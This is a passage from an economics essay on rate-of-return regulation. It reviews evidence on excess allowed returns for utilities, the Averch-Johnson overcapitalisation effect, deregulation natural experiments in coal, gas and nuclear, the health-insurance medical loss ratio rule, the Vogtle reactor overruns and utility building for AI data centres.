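| Same model, assumptions that give a high cost | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Same model, assumptions that give a low cost | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
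| 1995 return, adjusted by the full change in Treasury yields | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 1995 return, adjusted by half the change in Treasury yields | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Return allowed to UK utilities | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 |

Almost every estimate is positive, and the central estimate shows an excess of 2 points or more in three of the four years. A defender of the commissions could point to the row with half the change in Treasury yields, where the excess had nearly disappeared by 2022. That row assumes that the cost of equity falls by only half a point when Treasury yields fall by a point. But commissions have passed on about half of past changes in yields, so a benchmark that does the same was bound to come out close to the returns they allowed. The central estimate is a better test because it updates the market risk premium each year.

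Under the high-cost assumptions, allowed returns in 1982 are almost 5 percentage points below the cost of equity. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis find shortfalls like this implausible because utilities kept investing heavily through the 1980s and 1990s. The size of the shortfall may well be wrong, but continued investment doesn't prove that returns were high enough, because a company with a duty to serve can't simply stop building. The case for excess returns is much stronger from the late 1990s on.

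### Why allowed returns fell so slowly

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimated that when Treasury yields change by one percentage point, the allowed return on equity eventually moves about half a point in the same direction, but it rises faster than it falls. Economists call this "rockets and feathers", a phrase from studies of petrol prices. Their method makes the two responses equal in the long run, so the difference in speed can't by itself explain a lasting gap. The half-point response can explain more of it. If yields fall by six points and allowed returns by only three, the premium over Treasuries grows by three points even if commissions treat rises and falls alike.

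Utilities also choose when to file most rate cases. Within the same company, the gap was about 0.14 points larger for each additional year that a set of prices stayed in force. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis interpret this as strategic timing, since a company happy with its return has no reason to ask for a new one. Falling yields may explain part of the result, because yields fell for most of the period and a return that stayed fixed for longer would drift further above them regardless of strategy. Either way, regulatory lag has the drawback of keeping an outdated return in place.

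There is weaker evidence that commissions are more generous when other costs are low, which fits Joskow's view that they care mainly about what customers pay in total. A doubling of the wholesale energy price was associated with a gap about 0.2 points smaller. (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's text gives 0.3 points for a 1% price rise, but the regression uses the logarithm of the price, so the coefficient implies the smaller figure.) Commissions also allowed about 0.3 points less when they decided a case after full litigation than when the parties settled.

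Commissions favor round numbers, another sign that they don't follow the formulas closely. Approved returns on equity cluster at whole percentages and, to a lesser extent, at halves, quarters and tenths. Rode and Fischbeck suggested that commissions were reluctant to go below 10%. For a utility with a $10 billion rate base, half of it financed by shareholders, rounding to the nearest half a percentage point could change the return by up to $12.5 million a year.

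### Did higher returns lead to more capital?

To see whether utilities responded to the excess, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimated this equation:

change in log(capital) = α × change in the gap + month effect + error

Each observation is one rate case. Capital is the value of the utility's plant at the end of the period the case covers, and the gap is the allowed return on equity minus the ten-year Treasury yield. Looking at changes from one case to the next removes permanent differences between companies, such as the density of their territory. The month effect removes anything that affected all utilities at once.

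Across 1,298 rate cases, α was 0.034, meaning that one more percentage point of return went with about 3.4% more capital, with a margin of error from roughly 1% to 6%. Operating costs showed no clear change, so the companies shifted towards capital, as Averch and Johnson would predict. The increase was clearest in local distribution networks. Estimates for power plants and long-distance lines were also positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

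The main estimate has changed between versions. One early draft by Dunkle Werner and Jarvis reported about 5% more *new investment* per point, which is a different measure, and another draft gave 2–4%. The 2025 working paper says that an extra point "increases capital assets by 3–4%". *Rate of return regulation revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2026), the version published in the *Journal of Public Economics*, says more cautiously that it "corresponds to" an increase of 2–4%.

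That caution seems right. When Dunkle Werner and Jarvis replaced the Treasury yield with other benchmarks, the eight estimates ranged from 0.6% to 3.6%, and four were not statistically significant. They also ran regressions that compare levels of capital instead of changes. The two versions with the fewest controls gave about −8%, though neither was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the two with more controls gave 10% and 4%. The result isn't firmly established, because its sign changes with the choice of controls, although there are good reasons to prefer the versions with more controls.

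The larger difficulty is that commissions don't set returns at random. A state might appoint commissioners friendlier to utilities, who then allow higher returns and approve more projects. Capital would rise with the return even if the return didn't affect what the company wanted to build. Causation could also run the other way, if a commission that wants more construction, perhaps for the jobs, raises the return so that the utility can finance it. Comparing a company with itself over time doesn't rule out either possibility.

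Dunkle Werner and Jarvis looked for accidental variation in utilities' returns. Rounding seemed promising, because whether a commission rounds 9.8% up or down to the nearest half point should have nothing to do with the utility's construction plans. If utilities whose returns were rounded up then built more, the higher return was probably the cause. But rounding explained too little of the variation in returns to give a usable estimate, and so did differences in how states choose the test year. The data also don't show whether a utility built a new substation or bought an existing one from an affiliate. Such a purchase adds to the utility's rate base but not to the industry's total capital.

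Even if the effect is causal, it fits the general worry that utilities buy too much capital better than it fits the 1962 model. In that model, a higher allowed return makes the firm want less capital, which is the pattern Petersen reported. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that a higher return goes with more capital, so the two studies can't both confirm the model. Their result makes sense if customers barely respond to price and the commission raises prices to cover each new asset. The utility then earns the excess return on everything it adds, so a larger excess gives it more reason to build. This is probably closer than the 1962 model to how modern utilities operate.

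### What the excess return costs customers

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that excess returns cost American customers an average of $7.2 billion a year (in 2019 dollars) over the three decades to 2022. Changing the assumptions in the asset pricing model gives a range of $3.1 billion to $10.6 billion, and two of the other benchmarks give about $2 billion.

Of the $7.2 billion, $6.2 billion is the excess return on the existing rate base, which customers would have paid even if utilities hadn't bought any extra assets in response. The extra capital adds only about $1 billion. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis conclude that the Averch–Johnson distortion is interesting but largely a second-order concern for customers. In the utility sector, then, the most famous criticism of rate-of-return regulation seems to matter less than the difficulty of setting the right return.

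The $1 billion may be too low, though. As described, the calculation multiplies the gap by the rate base, so it counts the excess return on the extra capital but leaves out the ordinary return and depreciation, which customers also pay. For example, a utility with a $10 billion rate base, half of it equity, and a gap of 2 points would earn an excess return of $100 million a year on that base. At 3.4% per point, it would also add about $680 million of capital. The excess return on the added capital is only $7 million a year, but an ordinary return of 7% plus depreciation over 30 years would come to about $70 million a year.

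The added equipment probably has some value, since new distribution equipment can prevent power cuts. If it had none, overbuilding would cost customers almost as much as the generous return does. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis don't estimate the equipment's value, and they point out that other problems, such as slow permitting, may be causing utilities to build too little. They also note that the loss to society is likely smaller than the cost to customers, because much of the money goes to shareholders.

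### The utilities' reply

Utilities' returns became a political issue in 2026 as electricity bills rose. *Utility profits in the crosshairs amid affordability concerns* (Trabish, 2026) reported that states were targeting the return on equity, and that the industry was closely watching a Maryland rate case in which the consumer advocate wanted a lower return for the utility Pepco.

Defenders of the utilities replied that returns on equity (ROEs) have been falling for years. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *New Aii Report Finds Utility ROEs Have Trended Downward Over Two Decades* (2026) used this trend to challenge claims that returns are driving up bills. Caruso (2026), a former head of the US Energy Information Administration, argued from the same trend in *Jigar Shah blames the wrong target for rising electricity bills* that the data don't support a national story of "utility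 greed".

The trend is real, and Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found it too. But it doesn't rebut their criticism that the cost of capital fell much further than allowed returns did. If a commission lowers the allowed return on equity from 11% to 9.5% while the cost of equity drops from 10% to 7%, the excess grows from 1 percentage point to 2.5.

A better argument for utilities is that interest rates have risen since 2022, the last year in Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's data. In the earlier example, a riskless rate of 4.5% instead of 3% would raise the cost of equity to between 7.7% and 9.8%. An allowed return of 9.5% might then be almost 2 percentage points too high or slightly too low. Estimates that end in 2022 therefore don't show how large the excess is in 2026.

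Aaronson, a former secretary of the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, argued in *Don't gut the utility model just as we need it most* (2026) that cutting returns won't lower bills and will leave the grid more fragile. On Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's central estimate, the electricity part of the excess is about $5.9 billion a year, or roughly 3% of investor-owned utilities' revenue from electricity sales in 2019. Removing it would lower bills a little. Whether the grid would suffer depends on how useful the extra capital is and whether investors would still fund necessary projects at the lower return. British utilities have attracted investment even though their allowed returns were lower in most years, but their investors face different conditions.

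## Natural experiments: what changed when the rules changed

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis couldn't be sure that higher returns caused utilities to build more. A change in the law can give stronger evidence of cause if it applies to some companies but not to otherwise similar ones. The unaffected companies then indicate roughly what would have happened without the change.

*When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (Cicala 2014) recounts how some American states ended rate-of-return regulation of power plants in the late 1990s. Utilities there sold their plants or moved them into unregulated affiliates, which is called divestiture. A divested plant competes with other plants to sell power. Its owner keeps any savings, and no commission promises that the owner will recover its costs. By 1998 every state had at least held hearings on such a reform, but California's new market broke down in 2000 and 2001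 and the movement stopped, leaving the old rules almost intact in more than half the states.

Economists can estimate how much deregulation saved with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a deregulated plant's coal price falls from $40 a ton to $36, while the price at a regulated plant nearby rises from $38 to $39. Subtracting the regulated plant's change (+$1) from the deregulated plant's (−$4) gives a saving of $5 a ton. Comparing only the two plants' prices after the reform would give $3, because it ignores the $2 more that the deregulated plant used to pay. Comparing the deregulated plant only with its own past would give $4, because it ignores the general rise in prices.

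The method assumes that the two prices would have moved in parallel without the reform. States restructured partly because their electricity prices were high, so the assumption fails if expensive plants were about to get cheaper anyway. The reforms also removed the allowed return, the recovery of fuel costs and the commission's oversight at once. Any difference between the two groups therefore measures the combined effect of these changes, only part of which may be the Averch–Johnson effect.

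### Choosing pollution controls

Around the same time, a federal programme required power plants in 19 eastern states to cut emissions of nitrogen oxides, which form smog. Plants could install pollution controls or buy permits from others that had cut emissions more than required. Twelve of the 19 states had passed restructuring laws by 1999, and the other seven had decided against restructuring by 2000. Most managers therefore knew which system they would operate under when they chose how to comply.

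Their options differed mainly in how much capital they needed. Fowlie (2005), an early draft of a study of these choices, estimated the cost of each option at 588 coal-burning units. Selective catalytic reduction, the most thorough control, can remove up to 90% of the emissions and cost about $72 per kilowatt, or $36 million for a 500-megawatt unit. Adjusting how the boiler burns its fuel cost only about $6 million for the same unit, but its yearly costs per unit of power, including permits, were almost twice those of catalytic reduction. Each option's average costs were similar in the two groups of states.

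*Emissions Trading, Electricity Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement* (Fowlie 2010) found that deregulated plants were less likely than regulated or publicly owned plants to choose the capital-intensive options, as Averch and Johnson would predict.

But the comparison can't show which group chose the right amount of capital. Many owners of deregulated plants had poor credit ratings in those years, so they would have found it difficult or expensive to borrow $36 million. They also had to recover the money from uncertain market prices. Some of the gap may therefore exist because deregulated plants invested too little. And publicly owned plants, which Fowlie grouped with the regulated ones, have no shareholders to profit from an excess return. Confidence that customers would repay the cost may have mattered as much as the return itself.

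The number of permits fixed total pollution, so the extra controls at regulated plants didn't reduce it but freed permits for plants elsewhere to use. Fowlie found that a larger share of the pollution ended up in states with worse air, which were often the ones that had deregulated. The 2005 draft cites an estimate that moving 11 tons of emissions a day from North Carolina to Maryland for ten days could cause about one death. The average unit in the study emitted 15 tons a day. So a difference in price regulation probably harmed people's health, though neither the price regulators nor the designers of the permit market intended it.

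### Buying coal and gas

Cicala studied fuel, which is about 80% of a fossil-fuel plant's variable costs. Utilities earn no return on fuel, so under the Averch–Johnson model they have no direct reason to overpay for it. But since the 1970s many commissions had let utilities pass fuel costs into prices automatically, so if a utility worked to find cheaper coal, most of the saving would go to its customers.

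Cicala compared 87 divested coal plants with other plants that had burned the same type of coal in 1997, matching each divested plant with up to ten others within 200 miles. Distance matters because coal is expensive to move, and rail transport more than doubles the price of some western coal. Plants in Atlanta and Chicago might pay the same price one year and have very different options a few years later. The two groups' coal prices had moved together through the 1990s, which supports the assumption that they would have continued to do so without divestiture.

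After divestiture, the price plants paid for coal fell by about 12% relative to the matched plants, a saving of roughly $1 billion a year. The 2014 version of Cicala's study estimated that the price of gas rose by about 1%, well within the margin of error. The version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2015 also found that deregulated plants paid substantially less for coal but not for gas.

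The contrast is informative because the same utilities typically owned both coal and gas plants, and both went through the same reform. If companies overpaid only because customers covered the bill, gas should have become cheaper too. Cicala attributes the difference to how easily a commission can check each price. Gas is nearly the same product everywhere and trades at public prices, so a commission can see whether a utility paid too much. Coal varies in heat content, sulphur and ash, plants have to tune their boilers to it, and most of it sells under confidential contracts. A utility that pays a high price can blame its location or its boiler, and the commission can't easily tell whether that is true.

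A less interesting explanation is hard to rule out. If everyone can buy gas at the market price, a plant has little to gain from bargaining harder, however closely the commission is watching. Both explanations imply that regulation does less damage where prices are public, but only Cicala's implies that giving the commission better information about coal would have helped.

The lower prices were at least partly a real saving to society, not just a transfer from mines to power companies. Cicala found that divested plants switched to mines that had thicker seams closer to the surface and needed about 25% less labour to supply the same amount of heat.

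The evidence on capital comes from a separate programme to reduce sulphur emissions. A plant could install a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the exhaust, or switch to low-sulphur coal from the western states. Scrubbers cost around $400 per kilowatt, compared with $1,000 to $1,500 per kilowatt for an entire coal plant. Only 3 of about 200 divested units installed one in the first six years after divestiture, and by the end of the data in 2009, divested units were about half as likely as the matched units to have installed one. Divested plants more often switched to low-sulphur coal.

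This fits the Averch–Johnson effect, but a scrubber also lets a plant keep burning high-sulphur coal from local mines, which had influence with state governments. Among plants that had bought coal in their own state, the share of coal from local mines fell by about 25% after divestiture, relative to the matched plants. Cicala says he can't use the data to separate utilities' wish for a larger rate base from political pressure to protect local coal. Both may well have contributed, since the utility and the mines each gained from a scrubber.

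Plants that hadn't switched to western coal accounted for about 90% of the 12% saving, so most of it has to do with weak incentives to bargain rather than a preference for capital.

### The dispute over seven plants in Illinois

Han, Houde and colleagues (2021), in a comment also titled *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, reproduced the 12% estimate and then tried statistical methods that give less weight to extreme cases. Four such methods gave price reductions of 3% to 5%, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the difference came from seven plants owned by Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), the utility that serves Chicago.

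ComEd signed long-term contracts for western coal during the energy crisis of the 1970s. Coal then became much cheaper, and other utilities renegotiated or bought out their contracts in the 1980s, but ComEd mostly delayed its deliveries. By the early 1990s it was paying about twice the market price. In 1990 it paid $55.62 a ton for coal from a Montana mine that sold the same coal to Detroit Edison for $30.16.

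The city of Chicago and state officials began to object in 1988, and the Illinois commission investigated. ComEd renegotiated the contracts in 1992, and in a 1993 settlement it had to refund customers for some of its past coal spending. The state did not hold its first hearing on restructuring until 1995. According to Han and colleagues, about two-thirds of the fall in ComEd's coal price came before it gave up its plants. They argue that the price would probably have kept falling under regulation, so comparing ComEd's plants with others attributes to deregulation a decline that was already under way.

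Without ComEd in the data, the estimated effect of divestiture was about 6%. Allowing for ComEd's existing downward trend gave 5% or 6%, depending on the method.

Han and colleagues also questioned how certain the original estimate was. ComEd negotiated its coal contracts for the whole company, so its seven plants are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. When they allowed for correlation among plants owned by the same utility, the 12% estimate was no longer statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a fall of about 24% to a rise of about 4%.

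In a reply, Cicala (2021) agreed that plants with unusually expensive coal strongly influenced the average. But Cicala argued that these plants got market prices only after deregulation, and that they responded normally despite their unusual costs. Coal and gas plants alike cut the prices they paid for fuel by about as much as they had been overpaying compared with their neighbours. Cicala saw no sense in excluding the companies that had the most to gain.

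Both sides are partly right about ComEd. The plants' new owner bought out the last expensive contract with the Montana mine, and deliveries stopped in January 2003. It's far from clear that a regulated ComEd would have done the same. But ComEd had paid the new owner $350 million to take on the above-market coal, so it had already covered some of the cost, and the lower price afterwards is not all a saving.

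For the average plant elsewhere, a fall of 5% or 6% is a better but very uncertain estimate. Even without ComEd, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 2%, so the data are consistent with both Cicala's 12% fall and no change. Han and colleagues didn't re-examine the results on scrubbers, gas or the productivity of mines.

ComEd's history also suggests that regulation controlled costs poorly. The regulated company paid far too much for coal for years while its competitors' contracts were getting cheaper. The commission eventually acted, after outsiders discovered what another utility was paying for the same coal. That fits Cicala's view that regulators do better when they can see a comparable price.

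Cicala's reply changes how to read the gas result, too. If gas plants that had been overpaying also cut the prices they paid after deregulation, the average change was close to zero because few plants had been overpaying by much, not because gas plants ignored the new incentive. A public market price would explain why large overpayments for gas were rare.

### Reactors ran more, but electricity didn't get cheaper

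Utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent producers during the same reforms. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2012) found that operating performance improved by 10%, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down. In their 2011 working paper, they valued the gain at about $2.5 billion a year and estimated that it avoided almost 40 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions.

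An independent producer loses sales every day its reactor is off, but a long shutdown doesn't shrink a regulated utility's rate base. The better performance therefore suggests that utilities had been getting too little out of capital they already owned, a problem that the 1962 model leaves out. But ownership became more concentrated over the same period, until three companies controlled about a third of nuclear capacity. A company with many reactors can move skilled crews between them and learn from each one. The 10% gain combines the effects of deregulation and consolidation, so it doesn't show how much changing the pricing rules would have achieved alone.

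Lower costs don't help customers if sellers keep the savings. Suppose a megawatt-hour costs $30 to produce and sells for $36. Deregulation cuts the cost by 5%, to $28.50, but sellers with few competitors raise their margin from $6 to $10. The price rises to $38.50, so customers pay $2.50 more than before.

In *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices*, MacKay and Mercadal (2022) used detailed data on US electricity transactions and found that efficiency improved modestly after deregulation, but markups rose by more than costs fell, so consumers paid higher prices. The main cause was the market power of wholesale electricity sellers. MacKay and Mercadal concluded that deregulated markets need careful design and monitoring if consumers are to benefit from lower costs.

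California may account for much of the price increase in restructured states. Knowledge Problem's *Have Electricity Prices Risen Due to Market Power?* reports the economist Jim Bushnell's observation that, without California, price increases in those states look much like those elsewhere. California's electricity is expensive for many reasons besides restructuring. Similar price increases weaken the claim that deregulation made most customers worse off, but give little support to the claim that it made them better off. Markups could still have risen if lower costs offset them.

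### A health insurance rule that rewarded higher claims

Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required American health insurers to spend a minimum share of premiums, known as the medical loss ratio, on medical claims. The minimum is 80% for individuals and small employers and 85% for large employers, and an insurer that spends less must refund the difference to its customers. In a footnote to the coal paper, written when the rule was new, Cicala compared it with utility regulation and doubted that it would save money. *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) tested this. A requirement that AI labs spend a minimum share of revenue on safety would have a similar form.

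The rule caps the insurer's margin as a percentage of premiums, but not in dollars. An insurer might collect $100 million in premiums from individuals, pay $75 million in claims, and spend $13 million on administration, including staff who negotiate with hospitals and check bills. The table shows what happens to its profit, in millions of dollars.

| | No rule | Rule, same claims | Rule, looser cost control |
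|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claims | 75 | 75 | 80 |
| Refund to customers | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Administration | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Profit | 12 | 7 | 8 |

Once the rule applies, the insurer earns nothing by keeping claims below $80 million, because every dollar saved goes back to customers. If it cuts $1 million of spending on negotiators and claims then rise by $5 million, its profit goes up. The insurer complies with the rule, but customers lose their refund and pay the same premium as before.

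Once claims reach 80% of premiums, the insurer has a second incentive, which is to let claims rise. If claims rise by another 10%, to $88 million, the insurer can charge $110 million and keep $22 million for administration and profit, instead of $20 million. Each extra dollar of claims raises the permitted margin by 25 cents. The insurer gains only if it can raise premiums without losing many customers, which is easier where it has few competitors. This resembles a utility's incentive to enlarge its rate base, but the insurance rule has no equivalent of a prudence review for claims.

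Cicala and colleagues used data from 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers that had usually been below the minimum with insurers that already met it. In the first group, claims rose almost one-for-one with the insurer's distance below the minimum. The increase was about 7% in the individual market and 2% in the group market, where the estimate is imprecise. Premiums hardly changed, although the rule was meant to lower them. Relabelling administrative costs as medical ones does not explain the rise in claims, because administrative spending changed far too little.

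Other parts of the Affordable Care Act took effect at almost the same time. For example, insurers had to cover some preventive care without charge and could no longer set lifetime limits on benefits. These requirements would distort the comparison if they raised claims more at insurers with low loss ratios, which seems possible if those insurers had been selling less generous coverage. But the rise in claims closely matched each insurer's distance from the minimum loss ratio, so these requirements are less likely to explain the whole result.

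The agency that administers the rule counts higher loss ratios as savings for consumers. It applies the old ratios to current claims and calculates how much higher premiums would have been. This assumes that the rule had no effect on claims, which Cicala and colleagues' results contradict. An insurer can reach 80% by cutting premiums or by spending more on claims, and the ratio doesn't show which it did.

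Higher claims aren't necessarily waste, because some of the money may have paid for care that patients valued or lowered their out-of-pocket costs. Some may also have gone to hospitals as higher prices for the same treatment. Cicala and colleagues couldn't separate these possibilities and drew no conclusion about whether the rule made society better or worse off.

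## Case records: gold-plating and how regulators have tried to stop it

Comparisons of many companies can measure an average effect, but they don't show how a commission ends up charging customers for something that cost far too much. Two completed cases have records detailed enough to help: a pair of nuclear reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, and the wires and substations that Australian electricity networks built around 2009–2014.

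### Vogtle: the bill and who paid it

Georgia Power, a regulated utility, owns 45.7% of Vogtle's Units 3 and 4. Georgia's commission approved the reactors in 2009, expecting them to start up in April 2016 and April 2017. Westinghouse, which designed them, had agreed to build them for a fixed price and so carried most of the risk of an overrun. That protection ended when Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017. South Carolina abandoned two nearly identical reactors a few months later. Utility Dive reported that the Georgia commissioners voted unanimously in December 2017 to raise the budget and continue construction, although their staff had recommended otherwise.

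Newsome, Hayet and Kollen (2023), in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*, compared Georgia Power's original budget with its forecast shortly before Unit 3 was finished.

| Georgia Power's share | Original budget | Forecast in 2023 | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $4.4bn | $11.6bn | 164% |
| Financing | $1.7bn | $3.5bn | 107% |
| Total | $6.1bn | $15.2bn | 148% |

For all the owners together, the cost rose from $14 billion to more than $35 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

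Toshiba, Westinghouse's parent company, covered about $1.5 billion of Georgia Power's construction cost under a guarantee. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulation* (2023) let the utility add $7.6 billion to its rate base and left shareholders to absorb the other $2.6 billion. Customers had also paid financing costs for years through a surcharge. Delays and overruns raised the surcharge's expected total from $2.1 billion to $4.2 billion. The commission's staff estimated the total cost to customers at $12.4 billion, including financing, taxes and the fuel that other plants burned because the reactors were late.

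### Luck, management and the incentive to build

Some of the overrun was bad luck. The Vogtle Monitoring Group's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023), written for the commission's staff, explains that companies had once planned seven twin-reactor plants of the same design. Early cost estimates assumed these plants would share engineering costs and a parts factory, and that enough workers would train for nuclear construction. By July 2017 Vogtle was the only one left. The forecast for the whole project was then $17.1 billion, while earlier estimates for three similar plants were $11 billion to $12 billion, adjusted for the completion date. It's debatable how much of this gap was luck, because part of it came from poor work by Westinghouse, a contractor Georgia Power had hired and was supposed to supervise.

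The project then went about $4 billion over the new forecast. The monitors blamed bad management for nearly all of the overrun not caused by COVID, which cost Georgia Power roughly $200 million. They had concluded by mid-2018 that the official completion dates were impossible. Managers chasing those dates had workers run single cables to individual components so that testing could start early. When crews later pulled the remaining cables through, they often damaged the first ones and had to redo the work. Georgia Power's witness testified that all of the company's spending was prudent. Because the parties settled, the commission never ruled on particular decisions.

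The incentive from regulation is harder to isolate. Newsome and colleagues calculated that increasing the rate base from $4.4 billion to $7.7 billion would add $10.9 billion to customers' payments over the reactors' 60-year life. About $6.3 billion of that would be pre-tax earnings for shareholders, which seems like a large reward for going over budget.

Most of the $6.3 billion, however, only covers the cost of capital. Suppose the allowed return is one percentage point above a 7% cost of capital and the reactors depreciate evenly over 60 years. The $3.1 billion of extra construction cost that the commission allowed would be worth about $340 million to shareholders in present value. They lost $2.6 billion on the construction costs the commission refused, so the overrun as a whole almost certainly made them poorer.

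The incentive probably had more influence on the decisions to start and to continue, because a reactor adds far more capital to the rate base than a gas plant does. The commission also judged whether to continue by comparing the cost of finishing the reactors with the full cost of a new gas plant. That is the right comparison, since stopping wouldn't recover the money already spent, but it depends on an accurate forecast. Suppose a reactor is expected to cost $10 billion and a gas alternative $12 billion, including fuel. After spending $6 billion, the utility finds that finishing the reactor will take another $8 billion. Finishing is still cheaper than switching to gas, but the reactor ends up costing $14 billion. Georgia Power gave the commission eleven cost estimates for Vogtle, and at least the first ten were materially inaccurate.

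Newsome and colleagues found that Vogtle would cost customers more than gas plants under all nine combinations of gas and carbon prices they tested. The highest carbon price was $20 a ton, so someone who puts a much higher value on avoiding emissions could still think the reactors were worth buying.

We can't tell from Vogtle how much of the overrun was due to rate-of-return regulation, because no American company has built the same reactor without regulated customers to pay for it. Companies that sell power at market prices may have decided against building one because it was a bad investment, or because the risk was too large for any private investor even if the investment was good.

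### Australia's networks

The Australian case involves many small projects with no single budget. In a 2018 article in the Australian Financial Review, researchers at the Grattan Institute, a think tank, estimated that the cost of the grid serving eastern and southern Australia had grown from around A$50 billion in 2005 to A$90 billion. They could not justify up to A$20 billion of the total by growth in population, consumption or peak demand, or by better reliability.

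The Australian Energy Regulator, a national body, set the revenue the networks collected from customers, which included a return on their regulated asset base (the Australian name for the rate base). According to Allens' *ACCC's plan to lower network costs for consumers* (2018), a law firm's summary of an inquiry by Australia's competition authority, the asset base grew by 75% in real terms from 2006 to 2017. The inquiry found that the resulting network charges were the main reason retail electricity prices rose over that period.

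The Grattan Institute's *Down to the wire* recounts that in 2005 the governments of New South Wales and Queensland ordered their electricity networks to build back-up equipment against even very unlikely failures. Demand growth then slowed as appliances became more efficient and households installed solar panels. The slowdown was partly bad luck, but the reliability rules were a policy mistake. A network that obeyed those rules would have overbuilt under almost any system of price control.

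Regulation made the mistake more expensive for customers and more profitable for the networks' owners. The competition authority found that the regulator had little power to review whether past investment was efficient before adding it to the asset base. The networks that overspent all belonged to state governments, so the governments that wrote the reliability rules also collected revenue from the equipment the rules required. That doesn't show they wrote the rules to make money, since fear of being blamed for blackouts could by itself lead politicians to demand too much back-up.

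The same national regulator oversaw networks in other states, where there was much less overspending, so the allowed return can't be the whole explanation. But New South Wales and Queensland had both public ownership and strict reliability rules, so it's hard to tell which mattered more. According to Energy Magazine's account of the Grattan report, the pattern doesn't "prove" private ownership is better.

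The Grattan Institute wanted state governments to write down the value of the excess assets, which would lower bills and cost the governments future revenue. New South Wales had privatised some of its networks by then. Writing down those networks would impose the loss on investors who had presumably paid a price based on the official asset value. Regulators can therefore refuse a cost much more easily before it enters the rate base.

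### Deciding which costs customers must pay

The Georgia commission applies the usual prudence test to managers' decisions and a reasonableness test to the result, often comparing it with a benchmark such as an approved budget. It can refuse a cost that fails either test, along with the financing and taxes that go with it. At Vogtle, the benchmark largely determined the $7.6 billion that customers had to pay. That amount was the $7.3 billion forecast that the commission had accepted after Westinghouse's bankruptcy, plus COVID costs and a few smaller items.

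It is hard for outsiders to contest a utility's claim that its spending was prudent. Georgia Power applied to charge customers for the reactors on the same day that the commission's staff filed a settlement they had negotiated with the company. Only one witness opposed the settlement, a consumer advocate who said customers shouldn't pay more than the original $6.1 billion. The commission gave her testimony no weight because she had not identified unreasonable decisions or calculated what they cost, and had never worked on a large construction project, a standard few people outside the industry could have met.

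Under pre-approval, the regulator decides before or during construction which costs customers will cover. In a 2017 order, Georgia's commission accepted $3.5 billion of past spending as prudent. It presumed that total spending up to $5.68 billion was prudent unless a challenger proved otherwise, and required Georgia Power to justify anything above that. Pre-approval reduces the hold-up problem, but the commission has to commit when it knows least about the final cost, and it relies heavily on the company's forecasts.

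Under the "used and useful" test, regulators check whether customers actually need the asset. If a utility builds a $1 billion plant based on a sensible forecast and the demand never arrives, customers would pay for it under a prudence test, because the decision to build was prudent, but shareholders would pay under a strict used-and-useful test. American commissions used this test in the 1980s, when utilities had far too many power plants. Colton, writing about a 1984 Iowa Supreme Court decision, argued that it was appropriate to keep the surplus out of the rate base. Supporters say the test gives utilities the same risk of losing sales that competitive firms face. Critics reply that managers can't do better than make sensible decisions with the information they have. Investors who face this risk will also want a higher return, so customers still pay for some of their protection.

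Regulators can even make overbuilding worse by refusing to let a utility recover some of its costs, according to *Disallowances and overcapitalization in the U.S. electric utility industry* (2009), a theoretical paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Disallowing part of a firm's capital lowers the return on all of its capital, and in the Averch–Johnson model a lower return leads the firm to use more capital.

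Suppose the commission allows a 10% return but always refuses a tenth of the firm's capital, whatever the firm buys. The firm then earns 10% on only nine-tenths of its capital, or 9% on all of it. In the earlier worked example, that drop raised the capital–labour ratio from 20% to 33% above the cheapest level. If the commission refused more than a fifth, the return would fall below the 8% cost of capital and the firm would stop wanting to invest.

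This is a weak argument against prudence reviews. It is strongest when a commission refuses projects indiscriminately, but a commission that refuses only wasteful projects makes waste less attractive. The argument also depends on one of the model's predictions, which Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's results don't support.

### Building for AI data centres

American utilities now face a similar risk of overbuilding, because they are spending heavily to supply data centres that may never need all the power. AI companies are the utilities' customers here, so this case is evidence of how utilities respond to demand from AI, but not of how a lab would behave if a commission set its prices.

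*Boom or bust* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2025) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centres will need $1.4 trillion of power plants and transmission by 2030. The figure isn't a total of what utilities plan to build, but some of their plans are large. Entergy, a utility in Louisiana, is spending $3.2 billion on three gas plants for a single Meta data centre. Dominion Energy in Virginia used to build about two substations a year but had 50 under construction in 2025.

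Much of the forecast demand may not arrive. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 gigawatts of planned data-centre capacity, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, faced new risk after the November 2026 midterm elections. A moratorium in Texas had already put 20% of the national pipeline at risk of delay, according to BloombergNEF analysts cited in *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (Walton, 2026). These figures overstate the loss of real demand, because developers often ask several utilities to supply the same project. One former Google engineering director estimated that utilities receive five to ten requests for every data centre built.

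Even a data centre that opens may leave before the gas plant built to serve it is paid off. Gas plants typically run for 30 years, while data centres sign contracts for 10 or 15. If a $3 billion plant depreciates evenly over 30 years, $1.5 billion of its cost is still undepreciated when a 15-year contract ends.

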